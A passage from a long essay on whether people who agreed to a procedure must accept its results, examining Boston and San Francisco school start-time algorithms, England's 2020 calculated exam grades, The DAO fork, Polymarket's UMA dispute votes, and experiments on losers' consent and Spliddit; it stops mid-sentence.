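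The Henderson's families had a different complaint. The policy should have protected their school from a 7:15 start on two grounds. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and the Henderson, which takes pupils of all ages, is also a high school. Like Gothenburg's parents, the families could accept the rule and say that the city had not applied it. The district might have answered that priority for special needs was one of several aims in a weighted total, so other aims could outweigh it, but people do not usually understand a promise of priority that way. To guarantee something to a particular school, officials have to write it into the program as a constraint.

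The families also had nowhere to take this complaint. The district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the algorithm for one school. Law professor Ellen Goodman argues in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, that a city buying such a system should require a way for people to challenge its results and see what everyone else would lose if those results were changed.

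The researchers suspected that those who objected most had benefited from the old hours. They showed Ito a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, while about 15 per cent of the school system's pupils were white. The old hours did favour better-off areas. Goodman reports that white pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, with 39 per cent starting then, and that under the plan about 54 per cent of every major racial and ethnic group would have started in that hour.

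Civil rights groups still opposed the plan. According to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the plan would put more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, in schools starting before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both sets of figures can be right if the high schools gained the popular times and the elementary schools lost them. The statement added that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours. After-school care for two children at one local YMCA cost more than $700 a month, so the same change in hours could be much harder on a poor family.

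A photograph of people at a meeting is weak evidence of who would have borne that burden. Bertsimas and colleagues found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils returned fewer surveys, so poorer families may have been missing from both the consultation and the protest.

Even so, the suspicion weakens one objection to the plan. Families with good hours in 2017 had them because the district had ignored its own rule about swapping hours every five years. They had arranged jobs and child care around those hours, which is a good reason to change the hours slowly, but they had no right to keep them permanently.

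The savings could have compensated families for some of the harm. The violin agreement included payments between buyer and seller. Boston, however, planned to spend its savings in classrooms, and a family that now needed afternoon care had no claim on the money. Fort Wayne, Indiana, made a similar change but did much more about child care. Education Next reports that the city's after-school programme grew from at most 350 children to 1,200.

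### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian of Yale on the same problem in San Francisco, and this time the new hours took effect. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, reports that all 133 schools got a new timetable in 2021 and that the district saved more than $5 million a year on buses.

In Boston, a full timetable had taken about 30 minutes to compute. In San Francisco, the team used a much rougher estimate of bus costs and got an answer in tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. The team collected a few thousand timetables that were good enough, rather than searching for the single best one. Officials could then tick boxes in a shared spreadsheet to set conditions, such as keeping a school from starting too early, and see which timetables were left. They ended up with three start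 times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30.

It is less clear how much say families had. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents among the people who explored timetables with the tools, and says that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. But UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes one for district leaders.

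San Francisco also had two advantages unrelated to its software. A California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from 2022, so the district could not keep its old hours. Its schools were also teaching online when it chose the new times, so families had to rebuild their routines anyway. A city without these advantages might have faced protests like Boston's even if it had used the same spreadsheet as San Francisco.

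According to the announcement from INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, most people approved of the new hours in a survey that covered almost 28,000 parents and staff at elementary schools. Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student poster from the same project, analyses 6,304 responses. If they come from the same survey, the larger number is how many people the district asked, and fewer than a quarter answered. The average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it depended heavily on the result:

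| Start time the family received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Families who got their last choice were, on average, more than somewhat unsatisfied. The better process had apparently not led them to accept their hours. The timetable stayed in place because there were fewer of them, or because they did not organize.

There is better evidence that people find it hard to say in advance what they want. Drossman and colleagues had language models play principals, parents and officials, each with fixed, hidden preferences, and discuss a ten-school timetable with an AI agent that could run an optimizer. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the agent found the best timetable for its partner 65 per cent of the time. When the partner had to explain everything in one message, the figure was 17 per cent. If even a simulated parent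 with fixed preferences leaves out something important, a survey taken before anyone has seen a timetable will probably miss a lot. But each simulated person was choosing for the whole district alone, so the experiment did not test what happens when their preferences conflict.

### How England graded pupils who sat no exam

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, records the promise that pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ministers also told Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible.

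For every subject, schools submitted a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. The grades were much higher than usual. At A level, the exams that decide university places, teachers gave about 38 per cent of entries an A or A*, the top two grades, compared with 25 per cent in 2019.

This could happen even if teachers were honest. Suppose each of four pupils has a 75 per cent chance of an A and would otherwise get a B. The best guess for each is an A, so the teacher enters four As, but on average only three of the pupils would have got one.

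Ofqual's model corrected for this by replacing the teachers' grades in larger classes while keeping their rankings. For a history class of 20, it worked roughly as follows:

1. It took the share of each grade that the school's history pupils had achieved over the past three years.
2. It adjusted these shares if this year's class had better or worse earlier exam results than its predecessors. Each new share was the past share, plus the share that national data predicted for this class, minus the share predicted for the earlier ones.
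3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It placed all the country's pupils in the subject on one scale of notional marks and set the grade boundaries so that the national results came out as intended.

Suppose this class's earlier results point to 10 percentage points more As than before, and 5 points fewer Bs and Cs.

| Grade | Past share | Adjusted share | Pupils, by the model | Pupils, by their teachers |
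|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| A | 20% | 30% | 6 | 8 |
| B | 40% | 35% | 7 | 6 |
| C | 30% | 25% | 5 | 2 |

Leaving aside the last step, nine of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teachers gave them. The pupil ranked third drops from A* to A because the class can receive only two A* grades. The quality of that pupil's own work matters only if it changes the ranking.

A school's past results are a poor guide for very small classes. With six pupils a year, one extra A changes the share of As by 17 percentage points. Ofqual therefore used teachers' grades alone where a school had about five or fewer pupils in a subject, and combined them with grades based on past results where it had up to about fifteen.

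This was a sensible response to a statistical problem, but it let small classes keep their teachers' generous grades while large classes lost them. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

### What the spring consultation settled

Ofqual consulted on its plans from 15 to 29 April 2020, while the country was in lockdown. Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) acknowledged that the government had already decided parts of the arrangements. Ministers had decided that pupils would get calculated grades and that the national distribution of grades should stay much the same. Respondents could comment on how to do this.

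More than 12,000 people and organizations replied to Ofqual's consultation, and Ofqual reported broad support for its aims. These included treating schools consistently and giving pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, both of which are hard to object to. The proposal that the model ignore whether a school's results had been improving had more obvious losers. In a leaflet for schools, Ofqual (2020) explained that few schools improved or declined steadily over three years, so forecasts based on trends would be unreliable.

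Ofqual had heard the main objection to its method long before results day. Emails released under freedom of information law (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021) include a warning that pupils would be judged on their schools' past attainment "and not on individual merit", and that this would harm improving schools. Ofqual still went ahead with the method, which most respondents seemed to accept in principle.

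### Why steady national results did not satisfy pupils

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised about 2 per cent. About 28 per cent of grades were A or A*, slightly more than in 2019, so national results were roughly as steady as ministers had asked.

A total can be right even when many of the grades in it are wrong. Suppose two schools usually get two A* grades each in history. This year four pupils at one of them would have earned an A*, and none at the other. The model gives two to each school. The total of four is right, but two pupils lose an A* they would have earned, and two others, who have no reason to complain, gain one they would not have earned.

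Ofqual had tested the model on 2019's pupils. In a typical A-level subject it reproduced roughly 60 per cent of the actual grades exactly, even though the test assumed that teachers would rank their pupils perfectly. Exam marking is also less precise than most people think, and a second examiner will sometimes award a different grade. But a bad exam grade is at least based on the pupil's own answers, whereas pupils whose grades fell in 2020 were marked down because of earlier pupils' results at the same school.

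In Rawls's terms this was imperfect procedural justice. There was an independent standard, the grade each pupil would have achieved, but, unusually, nobody could observe it. Neither the pupil ranked third nor Ofqual could prove whether the A was right. Pupils had no right to appeal against their teachers' grades or rankings. Ofqual's *Autumn Series Consultation Response Background and Analysis* (2020) describes plans for autumn exams for pupils who thought their grade did not reflect their ability, but most university courses would have started by then.

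Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August. Pupils protested in London and elsewhere, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grades. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher could keep it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### The regulator's defence and the price of the reversal

In July, before results came out, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) had called the model the critical tool for maintaining standards. The model was meant to make schools' judgements consistent. Without it, a pupil with a strict teacher would lose out to an equally good pupil with a generous one, and neither would know. This is a serious argument, and the reversal did not address it.

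Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told a parliamentary committee in September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades. Ofqual had first advised ministers to hold exams with pupils sitting apart, and calculated grades only because ministers rejected that advice. Taylor's defence was that the policy was at fault rather than the mathematics, which is close to what Ito had said about Boston. But Ofqual's own choices, such as how to treat small classes and improving schools, determined which pupils lost out.

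The reversal lowered no pupil's grade, but it still harmed some pupils, because A-level grades are valuable mainly as a way for universities to compare applicants. A pupil who had kept an A under the model now competed with many more pupils with As, and a pupil with a strict teacher was worse off relative to the rest. Some universities had already filled their places and asked pupils who now met their offers to wait a year, which left fewer places for the next year's applicants.

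The reversal also made it harder to return to the old standard. In 2021 schools again set the grades, without a model to lower them, and about 44 per cent of A-level entries received an A or A*. The share did not fall back close to its 2019 level until 2023.

Boston's reversal also had losers, though they attracted less attention. About three-quarters of the city's high school pupils continued to start before 8:00. A later start would probably have helped them. *Breaking the Early Bell*, a working paper on California's law, finds that the law raised the share of pupils sleeping at least eight hours by 13 per cent. Ito suspected that families who liked the new timetable had paid less attention to the dispute.

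### Approving an aim and accepting a result

Suppose a pupil agreed in Ofqual's consultation that grades should be consistent between schools. In August she gets a B instead of the A her teachers had given her. Because she agreed, it is harder for her to call consistency a foolish aim. She can still argue that the model was a poor way to achieve it, or that the model gave her the wrong grade.

This pupil had not made a promise either, whereas Amsterdam's parents signed a declaration accepting a procedure described in the rulebook. Ofqual would have graded her the same way if she had answered no, so her yes could not have given it permission. The argument from prior consent therefore lacks its first premise in her case.

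Setting an aim also leaves most of the decision open. San Francisco's officials had thousands of timetables that served their aims about equally well, and each treated different schools badly. Boston's families had backed a list of goals, but nobody had asked them how much sleep young children should lose so that the district could run fewer buses. The district settled that when it chose among the trade-offs, and it was the part people most wanted to dispute.

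A consultation can still lend a decision some authority by bringing out facts that officials have missed and showing that they took objections seriously. But it is a weak form of the democratic authorization that Stone and Mittelstadt describe, because people choose whether to reply and have no vote. In Boston, people from poor schools replied less often. In England, people had two weeks to reply, and ministers had already settled the most important question.

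Boston could have published draft hours for every school before the vote. Approval would then have meant much more, but the plan might have had less support, because parents would have judged it by how it affected their own schedules. The economics of early signing also predicts less support in that case. In Saint Paul, Minnesota, the district approved earlier elementary starts even though roughly half of families had opposed them. An official told Education Next that a decision based on popularity would have gone the other way.

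Saint Paul allowed at least two years between the decision and the change, and it planned to keep a 9:30 elementary school in every part of the city. One mother there disliked her son's new 7:30 start but had known about it when she chose the school over one closer to home that started later. By making that choice, she came closer to consenting to her result than any other parent in these disputes.

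## Blockchain rules that participants agreed to and then disputed

Boston's superintendent cancelled a timetable with one letter, but some agreements are designed so that nobody can cancel them. The parties put the rules into software that holds the money and pays it out automatically, and they accept its result as final. In 2016 the users of one such system reversed a result anyway, and more recently bettors on another have disputed who decides what its rules mean.

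### A contract that carries itself out

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept in identical copies on many computers. Quartz's *The Ethereum hard fork* (2016) defines smart contracts as agreements written in computer code that run automatically when certain conditions are met. The code and the money it controls are on the blockchain.

The violin buyer and seller could use a smart contract as their escrow agent. Each would pay a deposit and report a number, and the program would calculate the payment and send it. Neither could stop the payment, and no court would have to order it, but someone would still have to hand over the violin.

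### The fund whose code was the agreement

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether. Investors bought tokens with ether and were to vote on which projects to fund. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016, they invested about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*.

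The fund's website explained the scheme in ordinary language, but the terms gave the code priority. Under those terms, which Bitcoin Magazine reprinted in a legal analysis, no explanation or other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees beyond those set forth" in the code. Investors who read only the explanation had therefore agreed to code they had probably never looked at.

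On 17 June a participant began using a flaw in the code to move ether into an account they controlled. They took 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund. The code prevented them from spending it for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do.

### Whether the withdrawal broke the agreement

Fortune (2016) pointed out that The DAO's terms in principle made any transaction the code permitted part of the agreement. An open letter attributed to the participant who took the money described it as "legitimate and rightful ether, claimed legally". Some Ethereum users agreed that taking it might not be theft, since the code was the law and intentions were irrelevant. Gerard, in *The DAO*, reports that others thought the system would stay sound only if people let incompetent contracts fail.

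If the code is the whole agreement, the third and fourth premises of the argument from prior consent, that the procedure ran as agreed and that the result lies within what the participants agreed to, are true by definition. Gothenburg's families could compare the software with the city's rule and see that the software measured the wrong distance. The DAO's investors had no separate rule to compare the code with, so any bug in the code was part of their agreement.

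The second premise is much weaker. Investors thought they were joining a fund whose members would vote on projects, because the website described it that way. They could learn from the priority term that the code would prevail over the description, but not that the two differed. Concerns about flaws in the code had begun to spread by late May, but few investors could have worked out what a flaw would let somebody do.

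Unlike the younger sister, who had an equal chance of winning her toss, an ordinary investor in The DAO had no comparable chance of gaining from the flaw. This weakens a possible argument for the withdrawal, that investors knowingly put money into experimental software and lost, like Posner's ticket buyer.

Courts have given this kind of defence some support. In 2017 a software failure at Quoine, a Singapore exchange, let a customer's trading program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, although its terms made completed orders irreversible. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this broke its contract. The judges considered what the customer's programmer knew when he wrote the program and found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, which would be hard to say of the participant in The DAO.

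In May 2025 a federal judge in New York set aside the wire fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had taken about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading platform run by smart contracts. The judge concluded that prosecutors had not proved he made a false statement to the platform. The lack of such proof defeats one kind of fraud charge, but it doesn't show that a person who exploits a program is entitled to keep the money.

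### Rewriting the ledger

Ethereum's developers first considered blacklisting transactions involving the withdrawn ether. Gerard explains that this would have let anyone clog the network with heavy computations that ended at the blacklisted account.

The alternative was a hard fork, a software change incompatible with the old version. It would move the fund's ether, including the withdrawn part, to a recovery contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change could take effect only on computers whose owners chose to install it.

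In a poll in mid-July, holders' votes were weighted by how much ether they held. Only about 5.5 per cent of all ether was voted, and about 87 per cent of that was in favour of the fork. Digital-AI-Finance, a set of course materials, reports that the fork went ahead on 20 July with the support of about 85 per cent of miners, the people whose computers add transactions to the ledger. LexBlog notes that investors who accepted the fork got their ether back without loss.

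Supporters of the fork could reply that the fund's terms bound its members but not other Ethereum users, who had always been free to choose which software to run. They could add that if the participant claims a right to whatever the software allows, he must also accept that others may install different software.

This is a good answer to the participant, but less convincing to a bystander who had never invested in the fund and had relied on the ledger being permanent. The fund held about a seventh of all ether, so some of the voters were presumably deciding whether to get their own money back. Hobbes's rule against judging one's own case would have excluded them from voting.

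### Leaving with a copy

A minority of users rejected the fork and kept running the old software. Their ledger became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the participant still held the 3.6 million ether. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount of each currency.

Because a ledger can be copied, the people who wanted the original rule could split off and keep it, and the majority did not have to force them to accept the new one. Losers in most disputes don't have this option. If the two sisters disagree about the toss, for example, they cannot each keep a copy of the house.

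But they could not make the other users join them, and a currency is worth little without people who accept it. From the fork to the end of 2017, ether rose about 60-fold and Ethereum Classic about 17-fold (Osterrieder, 2025). Ethereum Classic also had fewer miners, which made it less secure. Three times in 2020, somebody gained control of most of its computing power, which makes it possible to undo recent payments.

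### Who tells the software what happened

The DAO's code dealt only with ether, which the ledger itself records. A contract that depends on events elsewhere needs somebody to report them. On Polymarket, a betting platform that uses a blockchain, people buy shares in the answer to a question, such as whether a politician will resign by a certain date. A winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. A separate system called UMA settles the answers. Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the process:

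1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone may challenge the answer within two hours by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, it becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a challenge, someone makes a second proposal, which again becomes final if nobody challenges it.
4. After a second challenge, both sides argue their case in an online forum for a day or two.
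5. People who own UMA's tokens vote for about two days, and those with more tokens have more votes. The side that wins gets its bond back and half of the other side's.

UMA keeps votes secret until voting ends and fines token holders who voted with the minority. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* explains that this is meant to discourage them from voting for obvious falsehoods.

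### Whether Zelensky wore a suit

In 2025 Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who usually wears military-style clothes, would wear a suit before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules. The answer would be Yes if a photograph or video taken and released between 22 May and 30 June showed him in one. The decision would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting".

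On 24 June Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie. The BBC, the New York Post and one of Polymarket's own social media accounts called it a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. Somebody proposed Yes, but after a challenge, UMA's voters thought it was too early to settle the question. Another proposal of Yes, on 1 July, was also challenged, and the final answer was No.

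By then, The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports, people had traded $242 million in this market, more than half of it after the betting should have ended. That total counts every purchase and sale, so less money depended on the final answer.

Those who had bet on Yes argued that, under the rules, the outcome depended on what the press had reported, not on whether voters thought the clothes were a suit. The other side pointed to the unusual cut of the jacket and the missing tie. They also had a precedent, because UMA had decided that a similar outfit in May was not a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people would not think of it as a suit.

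The wording favored those who bet Yes, because the rules named press reports as the source. But the bettors had also agreed to let UMA's voters settle disputes. As in the Zeidman case, it is hard to tell whether the voters interpreted the rules badly or replaced them. Lindell's company could take that question to an appeals court, but Polymarket's process ends with the vote.

### The voters' own interests

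Losing bettors accused large token holders of rigging the answer. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30 per cent of the number used in an average vote, and nobody could rule out that they had also bet on No. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied the accusation and told DL News that voters want their tokens to keep their value, which would disappear if people thought the system was broken.

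The fines may have affected the result even if nobody cheated. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* argues that once No looked likely to win, token holders had reason to back it whatever they believed about the suit. If a voter is rewarded for voting with the majority and fined for voting against it, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the majority will choose No, they can expect to do better by voting No.

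- Voting No is worth 0.8G − 0.2L on average.
- Voting Yes is worth 0.2G − 0.8L on average.

Voting No is better by 0.6(G + L), even for a voter who is certain that Zelensky wore a suit. When the facts are obvious, voters expect one another to report them, and the fines encourage honesty. If the facts are unclear, voters may look for another sign of how the others will vote, such as the decision in May.

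Polymarket did not respond to either outlet's request for comment. It had handled earlier disputes in different ways. In a market on government spending cuts, the website named in the rules showed the cuts needed for Yes, but Polymarket decided the website was unreliable and refunded people's losses. In March 2025 a large token holder swayed the vote to settle a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal, and the market paid out on Yes although there was no agreement. Polymarket refused to refund losses in that market, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

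### A note that may have changed the question

One of the largest disputes of 2026 was over whether a sale had to be confirmed, as well as made, before a market's deadline. Polymarket had taken bets on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last six days of May. Polymarket then added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." After two challenges, the token holders voted to resolve the market as No.

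Polymarket could not overrule the UMA vote, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), but it issued a note telling voters how to read the question. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports one trader's complaint that this left voters no choice but to ratify Polymarket's answer.

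In July two traders who had bet on Yes sued Polymarket for breach of contract and deceptive practices. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes their claim that the note changed the agreed question from whether Strategy had sold bitcoin to whether anyone had confirmed the sale in time. They can cite Polymarket's rule that a clarification may not change a question's fundamental intent. Polymarket might reply that the deadline always applied to the evidence as well as to the sale. It can also point to its terms of use, which disclaim responsibility for disputes over results, as readon notes in *Strange Judges*.

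The traders have a stronger case than the people who lost the suit bet, because they need to show only that Polymarket changed the terms after taking their money, not that the voters made a mistake.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, summarized by The Defiant, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. At least 60 per cent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the answer. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court could vacate an award for evident partiality if the arbitrator had a stake in the result.

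Polymarket defends itself by saying that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts ever reach a vote, as quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. But some of those contracts are very large. In June 2026, bettors who had traded $345 million on a US–Iran peace deal were arguing over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine token holders had half the voting power.

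In August 2025 UMA moved to let only approved users propose answers, because inexperienced users often proposed them too early. Polymarket's guide still says that anyone can propose one. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* adds that anyone would still be able to challenge an answer. According to The Paypers, Polymarket has also planned its own token, which might replace UMA's in disputes. Neither change would stop people from voting on their own bets.

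### Where the power to override goes

Another response is to settle markets automatically, without a vote. Hyperliquid, a competitor of Polymarket, does this with newsfeed software run by the operators of its blockchain. Polymarket itself automatically settles five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin. But CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that a Stanford study found signs that traders with large bets were pushing the price used for settlement in their favour just before the five minutes ended. The price then moved back.

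Automatic execution strengthens some agreements. A program that holds the deposits would work well for the violin sale because the two reports and the formula determine the outcome. If a contract depends on the meaning of "suit" or "permanent", somebody has to interpret the word, and calling the result automatic makes it harder to see who interpreted it. The same would be true of a contract that two AI agents wrote in code.

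The DAO's contract excluded every override, but Ethereum's users, whom the fund's terms did not mention, were able to override its code anyway. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* calls these users the "social layer", a term used by Ethereum's co-creator Vitalik Buterin for the people who uphold and define the network's priorities. Nobody had agreed beforehand on who could vote on a reversal, how large a majority it needed or what would justify one. American arbitration law, by contrast, has a short list of grounds for cancelling an award, so both sides can know before they sign when a court might intervene.

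Reversing a result through a fork is still very hard. According to Osterrieder, the 2016 fork is the only time Ethereum's users have edited the ledger by hand, so for nearly everyone else the code's result has been final. Investors in The DAO got their money back because the fund held so much of Ethereum's currency that other users had reason to care. Someone who lost $500 to a similar flaw would have had an equally good complaint but no prospect of a fork.

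## Experiments on whether losers accept the result

Ethereum's dissenters could copy the ledger and leave, but most people who lose under an agreed procedure have to live with the result or fight it. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for losers accepting the result as fair. Experiments on losers' consent measure perceived legitimacy, not normative legitimacy.

### Control, voice and respect

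In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared two ways of running a trial. In one, each side's lawyer presented that side's evidence, and in the other, an investigator working for the judge gathered it all. Participants in their mock disputes tended to think the first way was fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes process control, influence over the evidence and how the decision-maker interprets it, from outcome control, the power to appeal against the result or change it.

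Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people think a result is fairer if they can give their opinion, even after the decision is final. The psychologist Tom Tyler thought this was because people take how they are treated as a sign of their standing. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed more than 1,500 Chicago residents, many of whom had dealt with the police or courts. Those who thought officials had treated them fairly and with respect were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law.

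If Tyler is right, an arbitrator can do a good deal to reconcile the loser to the result by listening. But a survey like this has a weakness, because people who get what they want may be more inclined to say that everyone treated them fairly.

### The procedure against the outcome

Esaiasson and colleagues, political scientists in Sweden, separated the effect of the procedure from that of the decision in 28 experiments. They asked people which decision they preferred, then randomly varied both the procedure and the decision. Afterwards they asked people how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

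Eighteen of the experiments were hypothetical. In several, participants imagined that citizens, politicians or officials in their municipality had either banned religious symbols in schools or refused to. In nine others, the researchers gave high school classes real money, an average of about $290 per class, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, which had been decided either by referendum or by the council.

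The table shows how much each factor changed acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows are simple averages of the published effects.

| Experiments | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hypothetical | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 9 with school classes | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Begging ban | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In the begging experiment, people who got the decision they wanted were more willing to accept it than people who didn't, by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale. Holding a referendum made a difference of about a seventh of a point, which could easily have been chance.

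These results are consistent with the link that Tyler found, since people who thought the process was fair were much more willing to accept the decision. But getting the decision they wanted raised people's opinion of the process about twice as much as holding a referendum did. A government that improves its procedure changes only a small part of what makes people consider that procedure fair.

In one school experiment, the experimenters broke the rules in some classes by making everyone vote again to help the side that had lost. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in classes where they let the first vote stand, the largest effect of procedure in any of the school experiments. People may care more about whether someone has tampered with a procedure than about which of two respectable procedures is used, but this was a single experiment with 210 pupils.

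Losing seems to have reduced acceptance less when the money was real than when it was imagined. Among participants who only imagined the choice between charity and a celebration, getting their way raised acceptance by about 0.5, more than twice the average for the classes with real money. But the classes had also discussed the choice for around twenty minutes, which may have softened the loss, and each pupil's share of the money was only about $13, so the stakes were much lower than in decisions about jobs or kidney transplants.

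Esaiasson and colleagues studied policies that affect many people at once, whereas Tyler's respondents had often dealt with an official in person, as the parties to an arbitration do. Esaiasson and colleagues measured acceptance right after the decision, and they acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the years. Regret can also fade, as it did among Amsterdam's pupils.

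In a separate study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but only if people believed the politicians had paid attention to them. Like the parents in Boston, the losers were hard to convince of this.

### How Spliddit divides things

Spliddit is a website for dividing rent, chores, goods or credit for shared work. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia built it with his students at Carnegie Mellon University. Its algorithms provably meet certain standards of fairness.

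Each person spreads 1,000 points over the goods being divided to show how much they want each one. A share is proportional if its owner values it at no less than an equal part of the total, which is 500 points for two people. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. With two people these conditions are the same, because whatever is not in one share is in the other. With three people they can differ, because someone who values their own share at 340 points has more than a third of the total but will still envy a person whose share they value at 500.

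Suppose the two sisters also inherited a piano, a car and twelve bottles of wine.

| Item | Elder's points | Younger's points | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 550 | 200 | $1,000 |
| Car | 250 | 500 | $5,000 |
| Wine | 200 | 300 | $240 |

If each item goes to the sister who gave it more points, the elder has 550 points and the younger has 800. Moving half the wine to the elder gives them 650 each. Each sister values the other's share at only 350, and no other division would be better for one without being worse for the other. If each sister values her half of the cash at 500 points, both would much prefer this division to selling everything and splitting the money. But the elder's share would sell for $1,120 and the younger's for $5,120.

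The guarantees are weaker for larger groups and for items that can't be split. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, describe one that gives each person at least two-thirds of what they could be sure of getting if they sorted the goods into piles and chose last.

### Why a provably fair division can seem unfair

Lee and Baykal had 55 people use Spliddit in groups of two to five. Some groups divided real snacks, or the credit and prize money for a guessing game, while others divided the rent or chores of an imaginary flat. On a seven-point scale, 30 per cent of people rated the fairness of their own result at 4 or below, and 36 per cent rated the group's result that low. These figures include people who chose 4, the neutral midpoint.

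In interviews, about two-thirds of participants said that a fair division should give people similar amounts, whatever their preferences. They would presumably object to the sisters' division because one share is worth over four times as much as the other. Some objected even when they had received more themselves. One said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair".

Others wanted to give way to someone who was older, had less money or had a good reason for wanting a particular item. Users can do this on Spliddit only by entering false preferences. Spliddit also gives everyone the same number of points, so someone who hardly cares about the snacks has as much influence as someone who cares a lot.

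The numbers people entered were often unreliable. For chores, the site picked one task at random and asked people to compare every other task with it, for example by saying how many times they would rather cook than dust once. People who disliked a task sometimes gave extreme answers, which distorted the division for the whole group. Others answered strategically, which did not always get them what they wanted.

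The proof assumes that people want as much as possible by their own valuation and that the numbers they enter are accurate. Someone who wanted equal amounts rejects the algorithm's standard of fairness. Someone who could not express how much they hated dishwashing may accept that standard but object that the algorithm applied it to inaccurate data. A better interface might satisfy the second person but not the first.

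Some participants did prefer the algorithm. Nine called it fairer because it was objective, and fourteen liked being spared an awkward conversation.

Lee and Baykal then compared Spliddit with group discussion. In a laboratory kitchen, 103 people in 33 groups divided chores such as mopping the floor and washing eleven dishes, either with Spliddit or by talking for up to ten minutes, and then did them. The groups that talked considered their divisions fairer, though the difference depended on how influential people felt in groups and how much they knew about programming. Doing the chores did not change their ratings.

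The groups that talked had no human arbitrator. They made the decision themselves, and everyone could object before it was final. This gave them outcome control, which the Spliddit groups lacked, so the result does not show that people think humans are fairer than algorithms.

### Explaining the result or letting people change it

Lee and colleagues tested outcome control directly, with 71 people who divided snacks and drinks costing $1 to $5 and kept what they received. Participants rated the fairness of the division three times:

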